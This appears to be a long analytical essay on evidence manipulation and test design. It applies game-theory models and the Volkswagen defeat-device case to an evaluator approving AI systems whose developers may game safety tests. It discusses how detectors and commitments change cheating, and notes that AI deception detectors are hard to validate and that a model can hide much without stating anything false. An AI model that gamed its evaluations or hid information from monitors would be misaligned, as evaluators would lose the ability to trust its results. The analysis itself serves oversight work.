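A companion paper, Sanchirico's *Games, Information, and Evidence Production* (2000), applies the theory to the kinds of evidence courts use. Three unrelated eyewitnesses who tell the same story under cross-examination are persuasive because honest witnesses agree without help, while false witnesses need coaching and want to be paid for the risk. Three eminent experts are persuasive if it would cost a great deal to find three who would contradict their own professional judgement. Any document can be forged, so a court has to compare the cost of forging it with what the party stands to gain.

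Evidence that was good enough for a small decision may therefore be inadequate for a large one. Suppose the value of approval in the running example rises from $500 million to $1 billion, while the test, the method of cheating and its $150 million cost stay the same. Manipulation then costs 15% of the value of approval, down from 30%. In the new equilibrium, the evaluator approves only 20% of systems that pass and rejects 81% of safe systems.

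The evaluator can also turn to people with less at stake. An observer who gains nothing from the decision has little reason to lie, so the evaluator can believe them without demanding expensive proof. But observers have to spend time giving evidence, and the evaluator needs enough of them. Sanchirico suggests this helps explain a change in English courts. Early juries consisted largely of people who already knew something about the case. As people's time became more valuable, letting the parties produce their own evidence became cheaper.

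### Good news just before a deadline

The timing of a favourable result can also be suspicious. In *Waiting For Fake News*, Boleslavsky (2023) imagines a police officer who thinks a suspect is probably guilty and a prosecutor who would rather drop the case than spend more time on it. Conclusive evidence might turn up if they wait. Neither knows what it would show, and both want justice done. But some officers are willing to fabricate evidence of guilt, and the prosecutor can't distinguish it from real evidence.

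Suppose the prosecutor plans to drop the case on Friday. A dishonest officer has no reason to fabricate anything on Monday, because real evidence may still arrive and could show he is wrong about the suspect. By Friday he has run out of time. The prosecutor knows this and distrusts evidence that appears on Friday. The officer would therefore do better to fabricate it on Thursday, which gives her reason to distrust Thursday's evidence as well.

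The same reasoning applies to earlier times, but usually not all the way back to the start. In equilibrium there are two deadlines. Before the earlier "soft" deadline, nobody fabricates evidence and the prosecutor keeps waiting. Between the soft deadline and the later "hard" one, a dishonest officer may fabricate evidence at any moment, and the prosecutor may drop the case at any moment. She still acts on incriminating evidence that arrives in this period, because enough of it is genuine. On average, both of them do only as well as if the wait had ended at the soft deadline.

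The more likely the officer is to be dishonest, the earlier the soft deadline comes. Beyond a certain point, the prosecutor gains nothing by waiting for evidence. If dishonesty is rare enough, she can do better by promising in advance to accept late evidence, because the officer then has no reason to fabricate evidence early.

A version of the running example shows why many fabrications at once would be a problem. Suppose 1,000 developers are waiting for a conclusive test result, and none of them knows whether its system is safe. In a normal week, 14 get a genuine good result and 6 get a bad one. If nobody fabricates, a system with a good result is certainly safe. In the last week before a known deadline, 20 of the developers without a result fabricate a good one. About 14 of those 20 systems are safe anyway, so about 28 of that week's 34 good results belong to safe systems. A system with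 a good result from that week is therefore only about 82% likely to be safe, which is not enough for approval.

However, an evaluator shouldn't assume that early results are free of manipulation. The officer in Boleslavsky's model waits because he wants to know the truth. A developer that already knows its system is unsafe, and won't have to pay for the harm, has no such reason to wait.

### How on-road tests exposed Volkswagen

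Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years while producing far more pollution on the road. To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the Justice Department's plea agreement with Volkswagen, the manufacturer applies by submitting results from a published test procedure. It must also describe and justify any device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. The EPA does not certify cars with a *defeat device*, which makes the controls less effective in normal driving without an accepted reason.

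In the official emissions test, a driver follows a set pattern of speeds with the car on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. These inputs closely matched the test procedure, according to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, the software turned on emission controls that were inactive in ordinary use. Diesel engines are hard to make both clean and economical. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, suggests that leaving some controls off improved performance or fuel economy on the road.

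Researchers uncovered this fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe were emitting more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. American limits were stricter, and according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, the ICCT wanted to use American cars to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It commissioned West Virginia University to test three cars.

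*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes road tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. The researchers drove the cars on five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and mountain roads, and drove one of them nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Their report did not name the manufacturers, but later slides from the university's CAFEE (2016) research centre identify the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The California Air Resources Board also ran the official test on the two Volkswagens in its own laboratory.

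| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the official test | Nitrogen oxides on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 g/km, less than 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested in this laboratory | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

On the road, the Jetta produced roughly 30 to 70 times as much of the pollutant as it had in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower than in the official test, where the engine is cold for part of the test. The road results also depended on driving conditions. The Passat averaged about six times the limit on its long trip but stayed below it on some flat stretches of motorway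 at a steady speed, so a single drive on such a road could have missed the problem.

The study showed a large gap but didn't establish the cause. The researchers proposed a technical explanation for some of the Jetta's emissions and warned against generalising from three cars. They delivered their report in May 2014. Volkswagen first told regulators that the cause was a software problem that a voluntary recall would fix. The EPA and California kept asking for an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

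About 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had defeat device software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software was reportedly in 11 million cars worldwide. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* describes the scheme as lasting a decade. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty.

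The official system included checks on cars after they went on sale. Manufacturers ran one programme themselves, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci reports that neither found a problem. Testing more cars in the same way wouldn't have helped, because the software could make a car pass the standard test every time.

Tests run by someone other than Volkswagen also failed to detect the software. California's laboratory tested the same two cars that had polluted heavily on the road, and both passed. European regulators relied more on government testing before cars went on sale, and they missed the software too.

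The road tests worked because they measured the same pollutant in conditions that Volkswagen's software didn't treat as a test. They also fit Sanchirico's condition for useful evidence. A car with effective emission controls can pass on an ordinary road at no extra cost to its manufacturer. A car with a defeat device can dependably pass on every road only if its controls stay on, so the manufacturer loses whatever it gained by turning them off. The researchers had no stake in the cars failing, and the group paying for the study had hoped to find that the cars were clean.

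A gap between laboratory and road results does not by itself prove manipulation. ICCT (2015) distinguishes Volkswagen's illegal software from the legal loopholes that let manufacturers meet the letter of the rules while their cars pollute more on the road. When the scandal broke, the ICCT had already found other diesel cars that exceeded the limits in real use, but only Volkswagen was accused of using defeat devices. The BMW's generally good results showed that a diesel car could meet the American limits on most roads, so Volkswagen couldn't plausibly argue that the standard was impossible to meet.

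## How better tests change error rates

After a scandal like Volkswagen's, the obvious remedy is to improve the test, and there are several ways to do that. The test can become more *accurate*, so that fewer unsafe systems pass when there is no manipulation. It can become more *tamper resistant*, so that manipulation does less to help an unsafe system pass. The evaluator can also get better at *detecting* manipulation and reject passing results it would otherwise have accepted.

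In the equilibrium with manipulation, 6.2% of unsafe developers manipulate, and the evaluator approves 40% of passes. The evaluator's expected loss is 0.70, the same as if it had no test.

### Accuracy on honest cases

Suppose a new test passes 10% of unsafe systems instead of 20%, and still passes 95% of safe ones. If nobody manipulated the evidence, a system that passed would be 95.7% likely to be safe, up from 91.7%, and the expected loss would fall from 0.575 to 0.305. Anyone who tried the new test on systems already known to be safe or unsafe would report a large improvement.

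When developers can respond to the better test, manipulation still gives an unsafe system a 95% chance of passing. Without manipulation the chance is now only 10%, so manipulating adds 85 percentage points instead of 75. To keep some developers of unsafe systems from manipulating, the evaluator can approve only 0.3 / 0.85 = 35% of passes. As before, a system that passes must be exactly 90% likely to be safe, which happens when 24.6% of unsafe systems pass. Since 10% would pass without manipulation, reaching 24.6% requires 17% of developers of unsafe systems to manipulate.

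False approvals fall slightly, from 9.9% to 8.7%, while false rejections rise from 62% to 66%. The expected loss is still 0.70. It would stay at 0.70 even with a test that no unsafe system could pass honestly, and 26% of unsafe developers would manipulate.

### Tamper resistance

Suppose the evaluator makes the original test harder to manipulate, for example by writing new questions for each developer so that training on old ones helps less. Without manipulation, 20% of unsafe systems still pass. Manipulation costs the same as before, but it now gives an unsafe system a 60% chance of passing instead of 95%.

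Manipulation adds only 40 percentage points to an unsafe developer's chance of passing, so the evaluator can approve 75% of passes. False rejections fall from 62% to 29%, but false approvals rise from 9.9% to 18%, and the loss is again 0.70. The share of unsafe developers that manipulate rises from 6.2% to 12% because each attempt is less likely to succeed, so more developers must manipulate to make a pass doubtful.

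This change raises the chance of approval for developers with safe systems from 38% to 71%. Unsafe approvals also increase, so a regulator that counted only those would think the change had made things worse.

If manipulation gives an unsafe system only a 50% chance of passing, it raises that chance by 30 percentage points but uses up 0.3 of the value of approval, so it is no longer worth doing. The evaluator can then approve every system that passes, and the loss drops to 0.575.

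| Unsafe systems that pass honestly | Unsafe systems that pass after manipulation | Unsafe developers that manipulate | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 62% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 95% | 17% | 8.7% | 66% | 0.70 |
| 0% | 95% | 26% | 7.8% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 18% | 29% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 20% | 5% | 0.575 |
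| 10% | 50% | 37% | 18% | 29% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 40% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0.305 |

The last three rows show that making a test more accurate can increase the evaluator's loss. An evaluator whose test has just become secure against manipulation, with a loss of 0.575, might then halve the share of unsafe systems that pass without manipulation, from 20% to 10%. Unsafe developers then have more to gain by manipulating the test, so manipulation becomes worthwhile again and the loss goes back up to 0.70. The evaluator benefits from the more accurate test only if it also cuts the pass rate after manipulation to 40%.

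### Why the gain comes at a threshold

An evaluator that approves only some passes expects the same loss from approving a pass as from rejecting it, so its loss stays at 0.70 whichever test it uses. A better test changes who gets approved and at first makes a pass more convincing, but more developers then resort to manipulation, until a pass is exactly as doubtful as before.

The evaluator starts to gain only when it could believe every pass and still be more than 90% sure that a passing system is safe. In the running example, this happens all at once because all unsafe developers face the same manipulation cost and so stop manipulating the test at the same point.

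Real developers differ in their willingness to manipulate, which matters especially for the effect of test accuracy. Suppose 90% of unsafe developers would never manipulate, because of scruples or fear of whistleblowers, and the other 10% face the usual cost. With the original test, manipulation by 10% of unsafe developers would be more than enough to make a pass doubtful, and the evaluator's loss is 0.70. With the more accurate test, the evaluator can still rely on a pass when up to 17% of them manipulate. All of the 10% manipulate and 18.5% of unsafe systems pass, but a system that passes is still 92.3% likely to be safe. The evaluator approves every system that passes, and its loss is 0.53.

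A more accurate test is worth having if few enough unsafe developers would manipulate the evidence when the evaluator believed every pass. If the number who manipulate can grow with the rewards, better accuracy on honest cases may achieve nothing.

### Detecting manipulation

Suppose the original test comes with a detector that catches a share of manipulated passes and never flags an honest one. The evaluator rejects every flagged system but imposes no other penalty. A detector that catches 37% of manipulated passes lowers a manipulator's chance of an unflagged pass from 95% to 60%, so it has the same effect as the tamper-resistant test above.

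| Manipulated passes caught | Unsafe developers that manipulate | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 62% | 0.70 |
| 25% | 9.0% | 14% | 44% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 20% | 23% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 5% | 0.575 |

The detector has to catch about 47% of manipulated passes before the evaluator gains anything. Below that rate, a better detector leads to more manipulation, because unflagged passes are more credible and the evaluator approves more of them. Penalties would lower the required rate by making manipulation less attractive.

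False alarms complicate this a little. If nobody manipulated, every flag would be a false alarm, so the evaluator would start to ignore flags and some developers would manipulate again. Suppose the detector catches 60% of manipulated passes and flags 5% of honest ones. In equilibrium, about 0.4% of unsafe developers manipulate and the evaluator approves roughly a fifth of flagged passes. The evaluator's loss is 0.583, close to the 0.575 it would have without any manipulation, so a good detector can still work well with a modest false alarm rate.

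Unlike a check on the developer's honesty, a check on the system itself reduces the evaluator's loss without having to reach a threshold first. Suppose that for a random 10% of systems the evaluator learns for certain whether they are safe, whatever the developer has done to the test. It makes no mistakes on those systems and still loses 0.70 on each of the others, so its average loss falls to 0.63. The on-road tests of Volkswagen's cars were closer to this kind of check, since they measured pollution and did not look for the software.

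### A sender who lies more when detection improves

Weak detection is useless in the running example, but that is one simple model, so the result needs checking against others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) starts from Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who designs an investigation to get as many convictions as possible. In this version, a *sender* makes a claim that is either true or false, and a *receiver* decides what to do. A detector flags a false claim with some probability and never flags a true one. The sender's only penalty for being caught is that the receiver then knows the truth.

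In the running example without any test, the developer says either "safe" or "unsafe", and the evaluator sees only this claim and any flag. With no detector, the developer does best by saying "safe" for every safe system and for 26% of unsafe ones. The developer's best test design has the same 26% because, in both cases, this rate leaves the evaluator just willing to approve.

Adding a detector that catches half of all lies doesn't change the false approval rate or the evaluator's loss, because the developer responds by lying more. It can now lie about 52% of unsafe systems, up from 26%, and still have its unflagged claims approved. The detector catches half of those lies, so 26% of unsafe systems are still approved. If the developer didn't change its strategy, an unflagged claim would be more than 90% likely to be true, and the evaluator would gain.

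This works until the detector catches 74% of lies. By then the developer is calling every unsafe system safe and can't lie about them any more often, so further improvements to the detector reduce the evaluator's loss. The loss is 0.57 if the detector catches 80% of lies and 0.31 if it catches 90%.

Past that point, the developer also sometimes says a safe system is unsafe, 24% of the time if the detector catches 80% of lies. If the detector flags the statement, the evaluator learns that the system is safe and approves it. If the detector doesn't flag it, the evaluator still approves the system, because just enough of these statements are lies to make approval worthwhile. The developer can therefore admit that a few unsafe systems are unsafe without risking rejection. Min and Ederer call this lying "counterintuitive", and it is hard to imagine a company doing it with a regulator.

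In this model, if the detector is weak and occasionally flags true claims, the developer gets fewer approvals but the evaluator's payoff doesn't change.

### How much depends on commitment

In this model, the developer commits to how often it will lie before it learns whether its system is safe, and the evaluator knows and trusts that figure. The nearest real equivalent is a developer that publishes a testing and reporting procedure in advance and can't depart from it. Without this commitment, a developer that had found out its system was unsafe would want to lie every time.

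Min and Ederer therefore also consider a commitment that binds only some of the time. In their numerical example, a third of cases are favourable and the receiver must be at least 50% sure before acting. Without detection, the commitment has to bind at least half the time for the sender to persuade the receiver. That minimum falls to a third of the time if the detector catches 25% of lies, and to zero if it catches 50%. As long as the commitment meets the minimum, weak detection still doesn't help the receiver.

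When commitment is weaker, the receiver gains from weak detection, but more detection can remove that gain. Suppose the commitment binds a third of the time. As the detection rate rises from zero towards 25%, the receiver's share of correct decisions rises from 67% to 75%. At 25% it drops back to 67% and stays there until detection reaches 50%. Below 25%, the sender can't persuade the receiver with an unflagged claim, so it lies in favourable cases, hoping the detector will reveal the truth. Once detection passes 25%, unflagged claims become believable, and the sender goes back to lying about unfavourable cases.

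The running example leads to a similar conclusion even though the developer has no power to commit. In both cases, the evaluator ends up indifferent between approving and rejecting, so it gains nothing from the extra information. Weak detection can help when the evaluator isn't indifferent. In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) studies a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align, and finds that complete honesty can then be an equilibrium even if the receiver catches fewer than half of all lies.

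Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, find that better detection can increase or decrease lying. Their sender knows whether his type is high or low and reports one or the other to the receiver, while a detector gives a noisy signal of whether he is lying. Improving a detector that catches few lies makes a low type lie more often, which they call the *persuasive effect*. Once the detector catches many lies, further improvement makes him lie less often, which they call the *dissuasive effect*. Min and Ederer's sender, by contrast, lies about nearly every unfavourable case once detection is strong.

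In the running example, the share of unsafe developers that manipulate also rises at first, from 6.2% to about 15% just before the detector becomes good enough, and then falls to zero. An evaluator that saw manipulation increase after it introduced a detector couldn't tell from this alone whether to abandon the detector or improve it.

Yang and colleagues also ask how to design the detector. For any given rate of catching lies, the designer wants as few false alarms as possible. Because false alarms can't be eliminated, the best detector is set to catch only an intermediate share of lies. A better underlying classifier may make it best to flag a smaller share of lies. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) gives some support for a more aggressive detector, since senders in its model tell the truth more often when the detector is aggressive than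 when it is conservative. The right setting seems to depend on details of the model that an AI evaluator would have trouble determining.

### Claims too vague to check

A detector can catch only a claim that could be false. Min and Ederer show that no detector helps, however accurate, if the sender may also say "the state is either good or bad", which is always true. The sender says this in every good case and in as many bad ones as it can while still persuading the receiver. Detection is also useless when there are more than two possible states, even if the sender has to be precise. With several degrees of safety, for instance, the sender has enough different claims available to get round the detector.

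Other models also connect checking with vagueness. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a receiver who has to pay to check a claim. In the receiver's best equilibrium, the best sender types make precise, true claims, the worst types make the same claims falsely, and the receiver checks these claims at random. Types in the middle make vague claims, which the receiver never checks. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) finds that when checking gets cheaper, the sender gives the public less information, because bold claims prompt checks.

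Fact-checking had a similar effect on real politicians in Italy. For *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with a leading fact-checking organisation that publicly corrected some politicians' false statements. Guriev (2023), in slides on the study also titled *Fact-Checking Politicians*, reports that the researchers followed 55 mid-level politicians for sixteen weeks and that ten of them had their statements checked. The checked politicians made fewer incorrect statements. In an earlier version of the paper, Mattozzi and colleagues estimate the reduction at about a quarter of a standard deviation and report that it lasted at least two months.

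This is evidence against the idea that people lie more when someone checks. But ten politicians is a small group, and public embarrassment gave them a reason to stop, which Min and Ederer's sender doesn't have. The politicians didn't make more correct statements, though. Mattozzi and colleagues found that they tended instead to say nothing or make claims nobody could verify. An AI developer could likewise replace "the model can't help with this attack" with "we have put appropriate safeguards in place". An evaluator can prevent some of this by asking questions that require a precise answer and treating a vague answer as no answer.

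### An experiment with fact-checking

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler directly tested the prediction about lying in an experiment with 240 students at Utah State University. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for guessing correctly. For each colour, the sender chose the probability that the message would be true. The receiver saw these probabilities, the message and whether a fact-checker had flagged the message as false.

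Four groups of 60 students faced a 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, that a false message would be flagged. Each student played 20 paid rounds in the same role, with a new partner every round. The chance of a red ball and the certainty the receiver needs match those in Min and Ederer's numerical example, so their formulas can be used to calculate how often senders should lie.

Senders did not lie meaningfully more or less often as the chance of flagging rose, though in theory their lies about a blue ball should double as that chance goes from 0% to 50%. Receivers behaved more as the theory assumes, with more of them guessing red when everything they had seen made red more likely.

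The table gives the predictions and, in its last column, a rough idea of the stakes. That column is calculated rather than observed. It shows how often receivers could guess correctly if senders lied about half of the blue balls, regardless of the chance of flagging, and never lied about red ones.

| Chance that a lie gets flagged | Predicted lies about a blue ball | Correct guesses if senders follow the prediction | Correct guesses if senders always lie about half of blue balls |
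|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 75% | 93% | 80% | 92% |

Even weak fact-checking helps if senders don't adjust to it, and Samad and Rentschler conclude that it does help. They suggest that senders don't adjust because they dislike lying, aren't sophisticated enough, or don't expect receivers to reason correctly.

*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) offers another explanation. In its experiments, people recorded true and false video messages about news events and wrongly expected the true ones to be more believable. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade, even though they were paid to lie, but most followed the incentive and lied when persuasion wasn't the task.

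*Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which senders paid for accuracy instead of choosing how often to lie. A sender picked an accuracy between 50% and 100%, with higher levels costing more, and earned $10 if a receiver endorsed the resulting message. In one version, a fact-checker deleted 25% of false messages and made the sender try again. Senders chose about the same accuracy with the fact-checker as without, but a much higher accuracy when a second sender competed for the same receiver. With both competition and fact-checking, they chose lower accuracy than with competition alone. So people do sometimes take less care when someone else is catching mistakes, although fact-checking alone didn't have that effect here.

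These results are evidence against Min and Ederer's model as a description of how people behave in such games, but weaker evidence about how AI developers would behave. A student playing for $2 may prefer not to lie, or may not work out that a better detector makes lying safer. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake can hire people to work it out, and may not consider it lying to choose the most favourable test settings. It can also learn over years, while the students had 20 rounds. But companies also employ people who dislike lying and might report it.

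There is little real-world evidence that better detection causes more lying. Min and Ederer mention that Donald Trump made false claims more often as fact-checking of him increased, but this is one politician, and the increase in false claims could have many other causes. The theory is most useful as a warning not to assume that a developer will behave as it did before there was a detector. The evaluator has to find out how much the developer's behavior will change.

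### What to measure before claiming an improvement

People who offer a new safety test usually report how well it separates known safe systems from known unsafe ones. In the running example, they would report the 20% and 95% pass rates. Those figures don't measure the pass rate after manipulation, which can be very different, as it was for Volkswagen's cars.

To estimate the pass rate after manipulation, the evaluator can give a skilled team an unsafe system, a full description of the test and a budget, and ask them to make the system pass. The team should also know about any detector. The amount they spend is a rough estimate of the manipulation cost, but the evaluator has to add the developer's expected losses from getting caught.

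If manipulation costs very little compared with the value of approval, its difficulty alone won't deter anyone. Suppose manipulation costs $1 million, carries no other risk, and approval is worth $500 million. Then manipulation pays if it raises an unsafe system's chance of approval by more than 0.2 percentage points. The evaluator therefore has to assume that every developer of an unsafe system manipulates, so the original test is useful only if manipulated systems pass less than 24.6% of the time.

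A detector's error rates are harder to measure, because someone has to know which cases involved manipulation. This is a particular problem for tools meant to detect deception by AI systems. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that it is hard to see how anyone could test a detector of strategic deception without examples that researchers are reasonably confident are genuine. Anthropic describes earlier results as discouraging, because detectors that worked on one type of lie failed on others. It also notes that a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. An evaluator can't tell whether a detector's catch rate is above the threshold without being able to estimate that rate.

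The evaluator should also look at how developers respond once the tool is in use, including whether the share of systems that pass changes. In the original equilibrium, 73.9% of all systems pass. This share would fall to 71.1% if the test with the 10% honest pass rate were introduced and developers didn't react, but in the new equilibrium extra manipulation brings it back to exactly 73.9%. If a supposedly stricter test fails no more systems than the old one, the evaluator therefore has reason to suspect manipulation, although developers may also have started submitting safer systems. The 2.8-point difference is only about twice the standard error with 1,000 systems, and an AI evaluator will see far fewer. Fewer precise claims or more missing reports after a new tool arrives would be another sign that developers are reacting to it.

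The evaluator needs to measure the rates of both false approvals and false rejections after developers have had time to adapt. With the more accurate test, a regulator that tracked only false approvals would see them fall from 9.9% to 8.7% and could truthfully report an improvement, even though it was now rejecting two thirds of safe systems. To measure both rates, it has to randomly sample the systems it approved and those it rejected, and examine them by a method the developers couldn't prepare for.

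## Setting the test and the approval standard in advance

So far, the evaluator has decided how to respond to a passed test only after seeing the result. An evaluator does better if it can commit to a rule in advance, because developers then respond to a rule they know will hold.

### What commitment adds

In the equilibrium with manipulation, the evaluator approves 40% of systems that pass the test, 6.2% of unsafe developers manipulate, and the evaluator's expected loss is 0.70. Suppose the evaluator instead commits in advance to approving 40% of passing systems, chosen at random. Manipulation still raises an unsafe developer's chance of approval by 30 percentage points, which is worth exactly what manipulation costs, so the developer gains nothing from it. Lowering the share to 39% would make manipulation a net loss for the developer. At 40% with no manipulation, the evaluator approves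 8% of unsafe systems and rejects 62% of safe ones, and its expected loss falls to 0.65.

The evaluator approves 40% of passes, as before. Without commitment, it rejects the rest because manipulation has made a pass doubtful, whereas with commitment it rejects them even though each is 91.7% likely to be safe. No developer is worse off, since safe developers still have a 38% chance of approval and unsafe ones still have an expected payoff of 0.08 times the value of approval. The evaluator gains because the 6.2% have stopped manipulating.

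Commitment also changes how much the evaluator gains from a better test. With the more accurate test, which 10% of unsafe systems pass honestly, an evaluator that commits can approve 35% of passes, and its loss is 0.56. Without commitment, the same improvement in the test left the loss at 0.70.

| Unsafe systems that pass honestly | Unsafe systems that pass after manipulation | Passes approved under commitment | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
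|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 40% | 8% | 62% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 95% | 35% | 3.5% | 66% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 15% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 20% | 5% | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 10% | 50% | 75% | 7.5% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, greater accuracy raises the loss without commitment but lowers it to 0.40 with commitment.

In the table, an honest test is worth 0.125 per case to the evaluator, and an evaluator that approves 40% of passes keeps 40% of that, or 0.05. This is a modest gain for a rule that rejects most safe systems. Making the test secure enough that the evaluated party gains nothing by manipulating it would gain the evaluator more, without requiring it to promise anything.

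### A stricter pass mark, with some mercy for near misses

An evaluator that sees a score can do better than a lottery. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test for an evaluator facing a party that can secretly make itself look safer than it is, at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration. Their main example is emissions testing.

Suppose systems' true safety levels are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and the evaluator wants to approve those above 0. Approval is worth 1 to a developer, and making a system look *d* points better costs 2 × *d* / (1 + *d*). If the evaluator sets the pass mark at 0, a developer at −1 can reach it at a cost of exactly 1, so every developer between −1 and 0 cheats to pass. If the evaluator raises the pass mark to 1, a developer at 0 would have to spend the full value of approval to reach it. Developers below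 0 would have to spend more than that, so they give up. Those between 0 and 1 can reach it for less, so they cheat, and the evaluator approves them.

The evaluator approves every system above 0 and none below it, so it makes no mistakes, even though half of the developers it approves have lied to it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification* and prove that the best test must rely on it. If the evaluator approved everyone above 0 directly, developers just below 0 would need only a small lie to get approved.

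This accuracy leaves the safe developers worse off. In one version of Perez-Richet and Skreta's example, the cost of manipulation takes more than half of what they would earn if the evaluator could see the truth. An evaluator that considers only its own two error rates will not notice this loss.

When manipulation is cheaper, even the highest possible pass mark doesn't put off every unsafe developer. The evaluator then has to give near misses some chance of approval without cheating. If *p* is the chance of approval at or above the pass mark *ŝ*, and *c*(*ŝ* | *s*) is the cost of making a system at level *s* look as if it were at *ŝ*, the chance of approval for a system that shows level *s* is:

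approval probability at *s* = *p* − *c*(*ŝ* | *s*), or zero if that is negative

A developer at *s* that manipulates gets approval with probability *p*, but its payoff falls by *c*(*ŝ* | *s*). The formula gives it the same expected payoff for showing its true level, so it has no reason to manipulate. Safe developers below the pass mark are also indifferent, but in the best equilibrium they manipulate, which raises their chance of approval to *p*. The evaluator can ensure that they manipulate by giving safe-looking scores below the pass mark a slightly lower chance of approval than the formula does.

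Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate three levels of cost. In the table, the multiplier is the 2 in the cost formula above.

| Cost multiplier | Pass mark | Approval of safe systems | Approval just below 0 | Approval at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% |

In the last row, the evaluator also rejects a fifth of safe systems. If it approved all of them, it would also have to give very unsafe systems some chance of approval to keep those systems from manipulating the evidence.

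Approving some of the systems that fail doesn't help in the running example. The evaluator deters manipulation there by keeping the chance of approval after a pass at most 40 percentage points above the chance after a failure. It could do that by approving every pass and 60% of failures, but its loss would be 1.85, because most systems that fail are unsafe and all unsafe systems are equally bad. Approving systems that narrowly fail does little harm only if those systems are nearly safe.

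### Marking results down when manipulation shows

Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that an evaluator that can see how much a developer manipulates would make no mistakes if it could commit to rejecting any developer that manipulated at all. An evaluator that can't make this commitment will still approve a manipulating developer's system if the evidence remains good enough, and developers know this. Perez-Richet and Skreta show how to design the grades so that manipulation still leads to rejection.

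This case uses the running example's figures, but with a test that would separate safe from unsafe systems perfectly if nobody manipulated it. The evaluator adds a middle grade.

| Grade | Safe systems | Unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 93.6% | 0% |
| Marginal pass | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Fail | 0% | 98.4% |

If nobody manipulates, a system with a marginal pass is exactly 90% likely to be safe, so the evaluator is just willing to approve it. Any manipulation puts more unsafe systems into that grade. The evaluator sees this and rejects every system with a marginal pass. A developer that manipulates therefore gets clear passes for some unsafe systems but loses approval for all its systems with marginal passes, including the safe ones. With these percentages, the loss is just large enough to deter manipulation.

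The evaluator's expected loss is 0.045. If it used the same test but couldn't see manipulation, it could do no better than approve 30% of passes, for a loss of 0.49. Even if manipulation were free, a suitable middle grade would hold the loss to 0.064. Perez-Richet and Skreta also show that the best test has a continuous range of passing grades, which lose their value one after another as manipulation increases.

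These figures are optimistic because the model assumes that the evaluator learns exactly how often the developer manipulates, and that the developer chooses that rate before it knows whether its system is safe. A developer that already knew its system was unsafe would have few marginal passes to lose. Evaluators can still use the design principle with a weaker detector. An evaluator that awards only "pass" or "fail" has no borderline grade to withdraw when something looks wrong.

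### Giving manipulable scores less weight

Some evaluators choose a quantity instead of approving or rejecting. An insurer sets a premium, for example, and a customer decides how much work to entrust to an AI system. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly such a decision should depend on a score that people can inflate. In their model, the score is

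*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *η* (eta) is the score the party would get without manipulation, which is what the evaluator wants to know. *β* (beta) is how much each extra point changes the evaluator's decision, and parties inflate their scores more when it is larger. *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate in general, and *γ* (gamma) is the party's own skill at manipulating it or willingness to do so.

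As with signal jamming, this doesn't harm the evaluator if everyone has the same *γ*. When *γ* varies, a high score may come from a good system or from a developer that is good at gaming tests, and a larger *β* makes it harder to tell which.

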